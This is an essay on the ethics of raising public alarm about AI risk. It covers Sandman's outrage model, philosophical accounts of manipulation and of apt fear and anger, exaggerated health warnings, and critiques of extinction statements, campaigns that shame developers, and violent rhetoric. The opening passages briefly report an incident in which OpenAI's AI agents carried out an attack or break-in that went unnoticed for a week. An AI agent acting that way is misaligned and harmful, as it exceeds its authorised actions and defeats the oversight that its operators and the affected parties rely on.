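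OpenAI shared a good deal of evidence with Wijk and colleagues but kept most of the control. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators took no payment and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The seven agreed questions (METR, 2026) didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The investigators also couldn't run the model mainly responsible.

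Readers argued about this under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That dependence doesn't make the findings wrong, and several embarrassed OpenAI. But a favourable report on one week in July couldn't have shown that the rest of the company's testing was safe.

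OpenAI also delayed Astra and stopped its own researchers from using the model that led the attack. Expensive steps like these are better evidence that a company takes a danger seriously than an apology, though OpenAI could reverse them at any time.

It also matters who breaks the bad news. Sandman notices that organisations check bad news far more strictly than good news before releasing it, so the reassuring facts tend to come out first. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) sent Altman a letter citing a Reuters report that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack for a week. If victims, reporters and prosecutors keep disclosing bad news before the company does, its next reassurance deserves less weight. Sandman recommends that organisations log every decision to tell the public less than the organisation knows, with the reasons. Few organisations would willingly show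 such a log to their critics, but a regulator could ask whether one exists.

Shared control can also be for show, as when a residents' panel can choose the colour of the fence but has no say over the noise. Even people with real power can misjudge a hazard, so someone independent still has to measure whether the danger has fallen as well as the anger.

### What outrage can cost

Campaigners who raise outrage are responsible for some of what follows, including hostility between people who might have worked together. In comments on the LessWrong post, some readers went quickly from criticising the investigation's narrow terms to accusing OpenAI of a cover-up. They may be right, but an OpenAI employee who wants more outside scrutiny will have a harder time arguing for it if colleagues expect abuse whatever they disclose. People who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms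 also compete for attention, and each group can come to see the other as a distraction.

Campaigners can use Sandman's six strategies on their own opponents. They can concede the best argument against them, admit an earlier forecast was wrong, and credit a company when it publishes something damaging to itself. The objection is that politeness doesn't always get results. OpenAI told California about its 80 incidents during an investigation that involved subpoenas, and the state still accuses it of stonewalling. Adversaries can be useful, and a campaign can press a company hard without treating all its employees as enemies.

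Warnings can also cause despair. A campaigner who convinces people that catastrophe is likely and that they can't prevent it may leave them miserable and no more active than before. Sandman replies that people are at their best when they face a hard situation together, and are more likely to panic or slip into denial when they feel somebody is handling them. This justifies candour about the danger, but it doesn't justify leaving people to face it alone. Someone who says she can't see the point of planning for the future needs company and ordinary support before anyone asks her to sign a petition. If she talks about suicide, the campaigner should help her reach a crisis line or a doctor straight away.

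The most serious harm is violence, and there has already been an attack connected with Altman in 2026. Critics of AI warnings argue that if campaigners tell the public that a few named executives are about to kill everyone's children, somebody will eventually decide that violence is self-defence. If a message reaches ten million people and one in a million draws that conclusion, there are ten potential attackers.

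One reply is that campaigners can't create outrage from nothing. *The Outrage Industries*, a Holmes Report article, compares activists to vultures, which gather where something has already died. Campaigners may not have invented people's anger about AI, then, but the article accepts that they amplify it, which could be enough to push one unstable person further. A better reply is that silence has dangers too. If the hazard is serious, people need to know about it, and those who can't learn of it from careful sources will hear about it from reckless ones. AI companies also give warnings, and a rule against alarming the public would have stopped OpenAI from calling the break-in a warning shot.

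One attack isn't enough evidence to judge how much warnings contributed, even if the attacker had read them, because many other people read them and hurt nobody. Campaigners can take sensible precautions without knowing this. A message that says disaster is certain and near, blames a particular person and offers no lawful remedy gives a violent reader most of his argument for an attack. Campaigners can avoid all four of these without hiding the danger. They can also condemn attacks without adding that they understand the motive, and report threats from their own supporters to the police.

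## When raising outrage is calibration and when it is manipulation

A campaigner who never encourages violence can still manipulate her audience. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and she makes a film that convinces viewers it is almost certain. She may think this helped them, because they were too calm before. Sandman's model explains how to raise and lower outrage, but to judge whether she is right, someone who uses it also needs a view about when it is honest to do so.

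### The argument for calibration

Calibration means bringing the strength of a feeling into line with the best available estimate of the risk. People who defend raising outrage as calibration are making an argument like this:

1. People's feelings about a danger guide what they do about it.
2. What people now feel about this danger is too weak for its size.
3. Strengthening the feeling therefore corrects an error.

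Feelings guide action, but not very reliably. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions make important things conspicuous, as fear makes us pay attention to an approaching tornado. Someone who feels nothing about a danger probably won't read about it. But in the Columbus radon trial, the film about the danger didn't reliably increase testing on its own. A campaigner who frightens people but gives them nothing to do may make their feelings more accurate without making anybody safer.

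An accurate feeling might be worth having for its own sake. Srinivasan (2018) argues this about anger in *The Aptness of Anger*. She imagines someone who knows about injustice and always acts rightly but is unmoved by it, and thinks this person lacks something. The same argument is harder to make about fear. A firefighter who knows exactly how dangerous a burning building is, takes every precaution and stays calm doesn't seem to lack anything. So a campaigner who frightens people should be able to say what the fear will help those people do.

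The second premise depends on an estimate of the hazard, and for AI those estimates differ at least a hundredfold. Even people who agree on the estimate may disagree about how much fear it warrants. Sandman gives two standards in *Watch Out!*, and they can conflict. He wants fear "proportionate to the size of the risk", but he also says the best level of fear is whatever gets people to take appropriate precautions. Suppose the radon in a house is ten times as dangerous as its loose stair, but a radon kit costs $20 and mending the stair takes a weekend. The owner should fear the radon more by the first standard but the stair more by the second, because it takes more fear to make him give up a weekend than to make him spend $20. Only the first standard supports the argument for calibration, because that argument assumes people's feelings are mistaken, and fear that is too weak to prompt precautions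 may still be in proportion to the risk.

Nobody can measure how much fear a given danger warrants, but a campaigner can check whether people's concern matches their own beliefs. A quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll both thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and left it out of their top two issues. Their concern looks too weak for the danger they believe in. The campaigner could close that gap by raising their concern, or by telling them that most AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance far below "likely". If she only raises their concern, she is leaving a doubtful belief uncorrected because it suits her.

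Strengthening a feeling that is too weak can make matters worse if it becomes far too strong. A feeling can also reach the right strength for the wrong reason. Suppose a fake video of a robot attacking a nurse makes a man worry about AI. His fear may now match the danger, but he will look out for robots and ignore the software that runs the hospital. When he learns that the video was fake, he may stop worrying altogether. Srinivasan says that anger is apt only if the person is angry because of what actually justifies the anger, and the same condition makes sense for fear.

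### What counts as manipulation

The argument for calibration is about what people end up feeling, but whether they were manipulated depends on how someone got them to feel it, and philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy ad", a television advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. A small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voiceover suggests that Barry Goldwater, Lyndon Johnson's opponent, was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the ad as a textbook case of manipulation, yet Noggle finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

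One account says that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. Hardly any public warning works that way, so almost no frightening message would count as manipulation. Viewers of the Daisy ad, for example, could ask themselves whether Goldwater was really dangerous. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational argument. Nearly all frightening messages would then be manipulative, including a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, even though the danger is real and the picture shows it accurately.

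Noggle's own 1996 account is more useful here. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from what he himself considers its ideal setting. The campaigner with the film is manipulating her viewers because she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and wants them to feel as if it were nearly 100. A colleague who made the same film because he believed catastrophe was nearly certain would not be manipulating anyone, though he might be badly wrong.

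Noggle also explains how someone can manipulate people with the truth. In his example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is anxious about losing her job. Jack reminds her of the possible lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. He hasn't lied, but he has made her focus on a fact that is irrelevant to the decision. A campaigner could do the same by bringing up a child's suicide during an argument about export controls on computer chips.

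Relying on the speaker's own view is difficult because she may not have one. An advertising team can test twenty versions of a message and run whichever brings in the most donations, without anyone asking whether the fear it causes is justified. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on one political advertisement, so it can be unclear whose opinion counts. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people good reasons. That would cover the advertising team, and it fits modern campaigning better than a theory designed for deliberate manipulators like Shakespeare's Iago.

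Other philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting their weaknesses. By that standard, a frightening speech at a public meeting is not manipulative, because everyone can tell that the speaker wants to frighten them. The speech would become manipulative if a campaign turned it into an advertisement and secretly aimed it at people who search for help with panic attacks. But guilt trips and nagging are open, and most people would still call them manipulative. The purpose of the Daisy ad was obvious too. It is better to treat secrecy as a warning sign of manipulation than as its definition.

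The political theorist Keith Dowding offers two conditions that a speaker can check for herself. As Noggle reports them, an appeal to emotion isn't manipulative if the speaker really feels the emotion and the same thing causes it in her and in the audience. Suppose a campaigner is terrified of losing control of AI and isn't bothered by data centres' water use, but talks only about the water because that draws people to meetings. She would fail the second condition even if all her figures were correct. If the water worried her too, she could talk about it honestly.

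### Fear fits danger and anger fits wrongdoing

Noggle's account depends on knowing which emotions suit a situation. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson say that an emotion fits when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Whether the emotion is kind, useful or morally good to feel is a separate question. A cruel joke, for example, can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. They also distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape, because the spider isn't dangerous. Terror of an ordinary wasp has the right shape, but its size is wrong because the danger is small.

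To fear something is to see it as dangerous, while to be angry about it, according to Srinivasan, is to see it as a moral violation, which distinguishes anger from disappointment. An asteroid on course for Earth would justify extreme fear but no anger, unless somebody had known about it and kept quiet. If a company secretly put a harmless dye in a town's water, the residents would have reason to be angry but no reason to be afraid.

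Sandman's "outrage" includes both fear and anger, which causes trouble when people use his model to decide how upset others should be. It's reasonable to say that people should be very afraid of a high hazard, but it doesn't follow that they should be angry.

Some of Sandman's twelve components of outrage, such as coercion, unfairness, dishonest sources and an unresponsive process, can give people a reason to be angry. Others, such as the possibility of a catastrophe or of harm that nobody can detect, can give them a reason to be afraid. Familiarity and memorability affect how strongly people feel, but don't necessarily give them a reason for either emotion. Strangeness alone isn't evidence of danger, even though a long safe record is evidence of safety. A campaigner who makes AI seem as alien as possible may therefore upset people more without telling them anything about how dangerous it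 is or who has behaved badly.

Srinivasan argues that anger is apt only if there is a real violation, the angry person knows about it, and the anger responds to it in proportion. If a friend lies about liking a meal you cooked, some annoyance may be apt, but lifelong fury isn't. If someone has good grounds to think she was wronged but is mistaken, her anger is excusable but still not apt. So if a campaigner accuses a company of hiding test results and later learns that it published them, she needs to tell the people she made angry.

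The most obvious candidate for a violation by AI companies is that they expose everybody to a risk without asking. But people do this to each other all the time. Anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at some risk, and hardly anybody thinks the driver owes them an apology. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, points out that Srinivasan's account needs a separate moral theory to say what counts as a violation. Most such theories would consider how large the risk is, who benefits from it, and whether the person imposing it takes reasonable care.

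The size of the hazard therefore affects how much anger is warranted, but only when someone is responsible for it. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in a decade, its developers are imposing about ten times the risk an American faces from car accidents, on billions of people who never agreed to it. Few moral theories would permit that without a very good justification. If the chance were one in a billion, imposing it would be no more objectionable than a trip to the shops. Other wrongs don't depend on the hazard. A company that breaks a promise to publish its safety tests has wronged the people who relied on it, even if the tests found nothing.

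Campaigners have a motive to blur the difference, because anger can help people who feel powerless. In an example of Noggle's, Mary has to cancel a picnic with her friends Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make Peter angry at her when only regret is appropriate. A campaigner who thinks AI developers are making an honest mistake, but encourages her audience to hate them, is doing the same thing. To justify anger, she has to say truthfully who did what and why it was wrong, for example that a company ignored its own safety team. Warning that "AI could kill us all" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify anyone's wrongdoing.

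Whether an emotion is apt also doesn't depend on whether it is useful. Srinivasan's main example is a 1965 debate in which William F. Buckley warned James Baldwin that Black Americans' anger would end badly for them. She replies that even if he was right, the anger was no less apt. An AI company therefore can't answer residents' anger just by saying it makes negotiation harder, and a campaigner can't justify unfair anger because angry people sign more petitions. Srinivasan is also troubled by people who tell victims to nurse their anger, because they may be using the victims for a cause.

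### How far to trust emotions about risk

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotion should play a larger role in decisions about technology. She says feelings like sympathy and indignation help people notice what a calculation of probability and magnitude leaves out, such as whether anyone agreed to the risk and whether the people who bear it also benefit. She also wants people to reflect on their emotions, because they can be wrong. Her position is close to Sandman's view that the public is usually right about outrage.

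Sunstein worries that a vivid picture of the worst case stops people from considering probability. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the median only from $7 to $10.

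Roeser and Sunstein are mostly talking about different emotions. Indignation may be a good guide to whether somebody acted unfairly, but the strength of people's fear doesn't reliably show how likely a disaster is. People can mix up the two. Readers in the Middletown experiment felt more threatened by illegal nuclear waste than by natural uranium, but both carried the same chance of cancer, so the lawbreaking was a reason for more anger but not for more fear of cancer.

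A campaigner can therefore give people a good reason to be angry and still leave them with a false idea of the danger. Whether a company does wrong by imposing a risk also depends partly on the probability of harm, so people who ignore that probability may end up too angry as well as too afraid.

### Sandman on honest warnings

Sandman accepts that warnings should frighten people, but he thinks experts owe the public an honest estimate of how big a risk is. *Dishonest E-Cig Warnings and the Ethics of Health Scares* (Sandman, 2019) applies this to small disease outbreaks that make the news because they are strange or terrifying. If experts are nearly certain that an outbreak will stay small, Sandman considers it "a moral imperative" for them to say so, even when they could use the story to win support for a bigger cause.

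Officials can still use the teachable moment. An honest official might tell people that the outbreak is tiny and will probably stay tiny, then give them three much bigger reasons to avoid the habit that led to it. Sandman takes the same view of gun control. He doesn't mind officials discussing it after a mass shooting, but mass shootings account for a small fraction of American gun deaths, and the measures that might prevent them differ from those that would prevent most other gun deaths. Officials who let people think otherwise may lead them to support the wrong measures.

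It isn't always clear whether an incident is an oddity or an early sign of a larger problem. Sandman thinks doctors reacted too slowly to the first signs of AIDS, and that health officials who aren't sure should take the risk seriously. AI companies' near misses can be unclear in the same way, so someone who describes a break-in by AI agents should say whether she thinks it is an isolated failure or a sign of something larger, and why.

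Sandman's most detailed example of dishonest warning is the campaign against e-cigarettes by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *A Promising Candidate for Most Dangerously Dishonest Public Health News Release* (Sandman, 2015) examines the agency's announcement of results from a survey of American pupils. Between 2011 and 2014, the share of high school students who had recently used e-cigarettes rose from 1.5 to 13.4 per cent, while the share who had smoked cigarettes fell from 15.8 to 9.2 per cent. The CDC's headline said that e-cigarette use had tripled in a year and that overall tobacco use hadn't declined. The news release first mentioned the fall in cigarette smoking in the middle of the fourth paragraph.

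The CDC made the evidence sound stronger with each description. The survey report said that nicotine "might" harm teenagers' brains. The news release changed this to "may", and at the press briefing the CDC's director sometimes called the harm likely and sometimes stated it as fact. Reporters asked whether vaping was replacing smoking, which Sandman thought was the most important question, but they got little answer. He admitted that nobody knew yet.

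It matters because vaping is much less harmful than smoking. Suppose it is a twentieth as harmful, which is roughly what British health authorities estimated. If a warning persuades 20 teenagers to stop vaping, and 19 of them give up nicotine while one takes up cigarettes, the harm avoided and the harm added are equal:

19 × 1/20 = 1 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.95

If more than one in 20 switches to cigarettes, the warning does more harm than good. This calculation leaves out teenagers whom the warning keeps from starting to vape, some of whom might have gone on to smoke. In 2018 the US National Academies found substantial evidence that vaping makes young people more likely to try cigarettes. That strengthens the CDC's case for discouraging vaping, but it wouldn't justify hiding the difference between the two products.

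The same dispute arose again in 2019, when people who vaped began to develop serious lung injuries. That September, when officials knew of a few hundred cases, Sandman thought the main cause was probably black-market cartridges containing THC, the active ingredient of cannabis. The Food and Drug Administration focused its warnings on those cartridges. The CDC mentioned them too, but its main advice was to stop vaping altogether until the cause was known. Investigators later found a strong link to vitamin E acetate, an additive used mainly in illicit THC products. The CDC's caution was more reasonable before investigators found that link than it looks now. But a teenager addicted to nicotine could have taken the advice as a reason to switch to cigarettes, which were still far more dangerous.

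Sandman admits that he isn't an expert on the health effects of vaping, and his estimate of the danger has changed. In 2015 he said vaping was at least a hundred times less dangerous than smoking. By 2019 he said it was at least ten times less dangerous. Someone who owes the public an honest estimate also has to tell them when it changes.

Sandman thinks outrage explains the CDC's behaviour. Tobacco companies had killed millions of people and deceived health officials about filters and "light" cigarettes, so the officials had good reason to hate them. He believes this hatred stopped them from thinking clearly about a less dangerous product. Paytas (2022) argues more generally that anger can help people fight injustice but can also impair their decisions. If Sandman is right, AI campaigners who distrust AI companies could misjudge a hazard in the same way.

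### Exaggeration in a good cause

In 2010 Sandman wrote that exaggeration was "genuinely more acceptable" in a warning than in a reassurance. His wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, had long thought he was too lenient about exaggerated warnings, and by 2015 he partly agreed with her. He still judged the CDC more harshly than he would an activist group, because people need to be able to believe the CDC when it says a vaccine is safe.

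In his Holmes Report article, Sandman says that campaigners and companies both choose their facts selectively and think of it as "misleading toward the truth". Neither side lies much. He gives the example, apparently an urban legend, of a company that couldn't sell its white salmon until it advertised the fish as "guaranteed not to turn pink in the can". He doesn't recommend misleading people this way to any client, but he admits that it usually works for activists, because the public expects them to exaggerate and doesn't much mind.

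Exaggeration isn't honest just because people put up with it. If listeners expect it, they will also discount what a careful campaigner says. When she tells them the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, they may assume she thinks it is far lower.

The best argument for exaggerated warnings compares them to smoke alarms. A false alarm is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill, so manufacturers make alarms sensitive enough to go off when there is no fire. If missing a fire is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1 per cent. This is a good reason to warn people about unlikely disasters, but not to say they are likely. People know that burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm, but an alarm with a recorded voice announcing that the house was on fire would mislead them even if it went off at the right times.

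Other people defend exaggeration, and sometimes plain falsehood, on the grounds that it saves lives. Sandman (2022), in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies*, describes volunteering for a branch of the American Cancer Society in the 1980s. The charity wanted to tell companies that helping employees quit smoking would save money, and commissioned a study to prove it. The study found that smokers saved their employers money by dying sooner after they retired. The charity suppressed the result and kept making the claim. When Sandman objected, he was told that health was a higher value than truth.

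He also accuses Anthony Fauci, a leading US government scientist, of lying early in the COVID-19 pandemic by telling the public they didn't need masks, so that hospitals wouldn't run out. Fauci later gave the shortage as part of his reason, which isn't the same as admitting that he disbelieved his own advice. Sandman (2021) thinks officials mislead people mainly because they don't trust them to cope with the truth.

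One of Sandman's examples shows how easily an honest estimate can go wrong. He argues that in a highly vaccinated country the measles vaccine is riskier for an individual child than going without it, and that doctors won't say so. The United States averaged fewer than 300 measles cases a year from 2010 to 2020. About one child in 20 with measles gets pneumonia, so there were at most 15 cases of pneumonia in an average year. Children received about ten million doses a year, and one dose in 200,000 causes a severe allergic reaction, so there were about 50 reactions a year.

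But these totals don't show the risk to a child who skips the vaccine, because measles mostly infects the minority who aren't vaccinated. Suppose 3.5 million unvaccinated children account for 200 of the cases. Each of them then has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of measles pneumonia in a year, or roughly 1 in 19,000 over 18 years. The chance of a severe allergic reaction from the usual two doses is 1 in 100,000. On those assumptions, the vaccine is the safer choice even for a parent who cares only about her own child. Doctors who decline to repeat Sandman's claim may think it is wrong.

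When Sandman complained that his clients' messages were misleading, they could document the lives those messages had saved, while he admits he had "scant evidence" that the messages were eroding trust. He says the pandemic has given him much more evidence. Trust in health officials did fall, but people had many other reasons to be angry with them, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from dishonesty. The losses from distrust are also easy to overlook because they are spread over years and over subjects unrelated to the original message.

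AI campaigners can't make the clients' reply, because nobody can count the lives that exaggerated warnings about AI have saved. They might argue instead that the stakes are high enough to justify dishonesty. Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. But the interrogator knows that the bomb exists and that persuasion has failed, whereas a campaigner doesn't know that a catastrophe is coming, and her audience has done nothing wrong and might listen to an honest argument. If she is wrong about the danger, exaggeration also hides the evidence that would let her audience notice.

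### Four questions for a warning

A campaigner can check a draft by asking herself four questions:

1. Are the claims true?
2. Does the strength of the message match my real estimate of the danger?
3. Is each emotion aimed at something that warrants it?
4. Would the method survive if the audience knew about it?

Suppose the campaigner who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 per cent cuts her film to 30 seconds. In the new version, a family is eating dinner when the lights go out and the children start to cry. A caption reads, "AI could end all this. They're building it anyway."

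The caption is literally true if she is right that extinction is possible. But the first question also covers what viewers will reasonably infer, as the salmon advertisement shows. They may think AI systems have already caused blackouts like this one, in which case she should say the scene is imaginary.

To answer the second question, she can write down her own estimate before making the film, then show the film to 20 people and ask what chance they think she puts on extinction. If the typical answer is one in two, the film is 50 times too strong. She could state her estimate in the film, or choose a less overwhelming scene, and test it again. When several people make a film, they should write down their estimates separately, because a team can easily make a film that suggests a higher chance than any of them believes.

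The word "they" is a problem under the third question. Viewers have good reason to fear extinction if the estimate is right, but the caption also encourages anger at everyone who works in AI, including people trying to make it safer. If she thinks a particular company did something wrong, she should name the decision and explain why it was wrong, or leave the anger out if she can't.

To answer the last question, she can imagine ending the film with a note that explains how she made it. "We chose a family because people care about families" would bother hardly anyone. "We think the chance is 1 per cent, but we left that out because people worried less when they heard it" would rightly make viewers feel cheated. This test can't catch all manipulation, since people who know they are being nagged may still give in.

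A sincere campaigner whose estimate is badly wrong could still answer all four questions satisfactorily. She should therefore publish her reasons with the estimate so that others can find the mistake. She should also ask someone who disagrees with her about AI to answer the questions, because colleagues who share her fears are unlikely to notice if the film is too frightening.

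## Judging real AI campaigns

A campaigner can answer the four questions about her own draft because she knows what she believes. Someone judging another person's message can check the facts, but has to infer the speaker's actual estimate from what he says elsewhere and what he is willing to give up. They can easily mistake an error for a lie that way, so they should hear the speaker's own defence first.

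### Plain warnings of extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

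Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he defended the timing by pointing out that the public hadn't been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

The statement is about priorities and gives no probability. People can agree with it without a high estimate of the danger, because its comparison with pandemics holds up even if the chance of extinction is small. COVID-19 officially killed about seven million people. If a pandemic that size happened once a century, it would kill an average of 700,000 people a decade. A 0.01 per cent chance of extinction in a decade means 800,000 expected deaths. The comparison is rough, because the official toll is too low and a worse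 pandemic is possible. How high a priority something should be also depends on whether anyone can do anything about it.

That probably helped attract so many signatures, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 per cent. Readers can't tell which view is more common, and many will assume that people who sign a statement about extinction think it fairly likely. The Center could have asked each signatory for an estimate and published the range. The list also can't show what share of experts agree, because those who disagreed could simply not sign.

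The statement doesn't blame anyone, and the Center was open about wanting to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Few readers would feel cheated to learn of that aim. In its announcement, the Center said it hoped to bring extinction "further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much less cautious. "It" means AI far more capable than people. In a 2023 TIME article, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions". The book's title leaves out both that condition and the words "I expect".

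Yudkowsky and Soares are still being honest if they are as certain as the title sounds, and Yudkowsky had said much the same in TIME two years earlier. On Noggle's account, sincere speakers aren't manipulating anyone, even if they are badly wrong. A milder title, chosen to seem reasonable, would have understated their estimate and failed the second question. The cover also shows whose opinion it is, and the book has room for their reasons.

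The title becomes misleading when somebody presents it as what experts think. On a placard without the authors' names, it reads like an established finding, but half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or less. The two claims aren't quite comparable, because the researchers' figure allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds it, and a 95 per cent chance that everyone then dies, would give a total of:

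0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%

But Toby Ord, who did separate the two steps, estimated a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives. That is alarming but far from near-certain.

Whether a warning is honest therefore depends on what the person giving it believes. If the campaigner who thinks the chance is 1 per cent prints the title on a leaflet, she claims a certainty she doesn't have. She could instead write, "Two researchers think everyone will die if we build this. Most AI researchers think that's much less likely. I'm worried anyway."

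Trippenbach and colleagues expect the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to catch people's attention but then make them dismiss the message, because it reminds them of death. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from 2023, argues that a busy listener who hears that doom is 99 per cent certain will conclude that the speaker is crazy without waiting to hear the assumptions behind the number. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to explain their assumptions sooner, but not to state a lower number than they believe.

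### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms that people already care about. Parents, workers and others would then put enough pressure on politicians to make them act, which they call "policy demand". They hope the resulting laws will cover more than the harms that prompted them. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single cause, the environment.

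John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Much of this is ordinary coalition building, in which people support the same law for different reasons. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, doesn't see concerns about jobs and children as side roads. He thinks those problems and extinction risk both come from a few investors and executives having enormous power and answering to nobody.

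Suppose a campaigner wants companies to test how their chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers. Her fear of extinction also gives her a reason to want companies to get used to outside tests. But she would want the chatbot tests even if AI could never threaten humanity, so she is being honest when she argues for them for the teenagers' sake.

Another campaigner thinks harm to children is trivial next to extinction. He shows a photograph of a dead teenager because it attracts an audience, then asks that audience to support tests for bioweapons, which wouldn't have protected the teenager. Every fact he gives may be true, but he is using the death the way Jack used lay-offs to win an argument with Jill about the holidays.

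The proposal by Trippenbach and colleagues falls between these two cases. They plainly think the harm to children is real and tragic, but they choose this issue because it mobilises people. They also worry that campaigns might stall at "shallow interventions", such as age restrictions on chatbots. An age restriction does little to prevent a catastrophe, but it may be the most useful rule available to a parent. They could reply that teenagers get round age checks and that proper testing would protect them better. A campaigner who believes that should argue it to parents, who may know more than she does about which restrictions their children evade.

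Their advice about vivid stories is harder to defend. They write that the death of Adam Raine, one of the teenagers in the chatbot cases, leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. They recommend using stories like his to make AI a political priority "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice relies on a false impression that she could correct. She can tell the family's story, with their permission, and add that nobody knows how many teenagers chatbots have harmed.

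Disclosing the strategy solves only part of the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs, but a parent who sees an advertisement won't have read the paper. The advertisement could say, "We think this law would protect your children. We also want it because it could help prevent a much bigger disaster, which is what worries us most." Parents could then decide whether the law still suited them. But disclosure wouldn't correct an exaggerated idea of how many children are in danger, or make a bioweapons test useful to a grieving family.

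Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. He fears that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would drop the risk of extinction and settle for popular demands, such as a halt to data centres. If he is right, a campaign that cares about children only as a means of preventing a catastrophe will have misled parents and still failed to prevent it, while one that wanted to protect children for their own sake will at least have protected some.

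### Blaming the people who build AI

Some people who fear extinction want the public to treat building advanced AI as shameful. They argue that listeners judge a danger partly by how the person warning them treats those responsible. If a campaigner says a company is gambling with everyone's children and then has a friendly dinner with its engineers, people may decide she doesn't mean it. They also think years of polite persuasion have failed, and that shame could make it harder for companies to recruit. They point out that many people who thought themselves decent have worked in industries that did terrible harm, such as tobacco.

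People who build AI disagree about the danger. An engineer might think the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent and hope her work will speed up cancer research. A campaigner who thinks the chance is 10 per cent and calls her wicked is treating a factual disagreement as wrongdoing. The engineer could still be to blame if she has refused to look at the evidence, just as a drunk driver can't excuse himself by saying he felt sober, but the campaigner would have to show that she refused.

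Suppose the engineer's colleague also thinks the chance is 10 per cent but stays for the salary. The colleague agrees with the campaigner about the hazard, so he owes the people he endangers a much better reason than his pay. Campaigners who use a slogan about "AI developers" condemn both engineers equally, along with people who are trying to stop the work from inside. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely. If shame drives these people out, the employees who remain may be the least worried.

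Blaming people for particular decisions is fairer than calling them evil. A campaigner can say OpenAI's staff let a dangerous test continue in June after a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The company can answer that, and readers can check who is right. If she says everyone at OpenAI is evil, nothing the company does could prove her wrong, so it has no reason to behave better.

Sherman went further than blame. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, this followed the discovery of podcast clips in which he said the right response to the race was to go to the companies' laboratories and set fire to them. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk. But he had literally recommended arson, and listeners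 couldn't hear that he meant something else.

In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that a movement can grow without causing more attacks, because decades of climate warnings haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. This is somewhat reassuring about warnings in general, but it doesn't justify telling people to burn down buildings.

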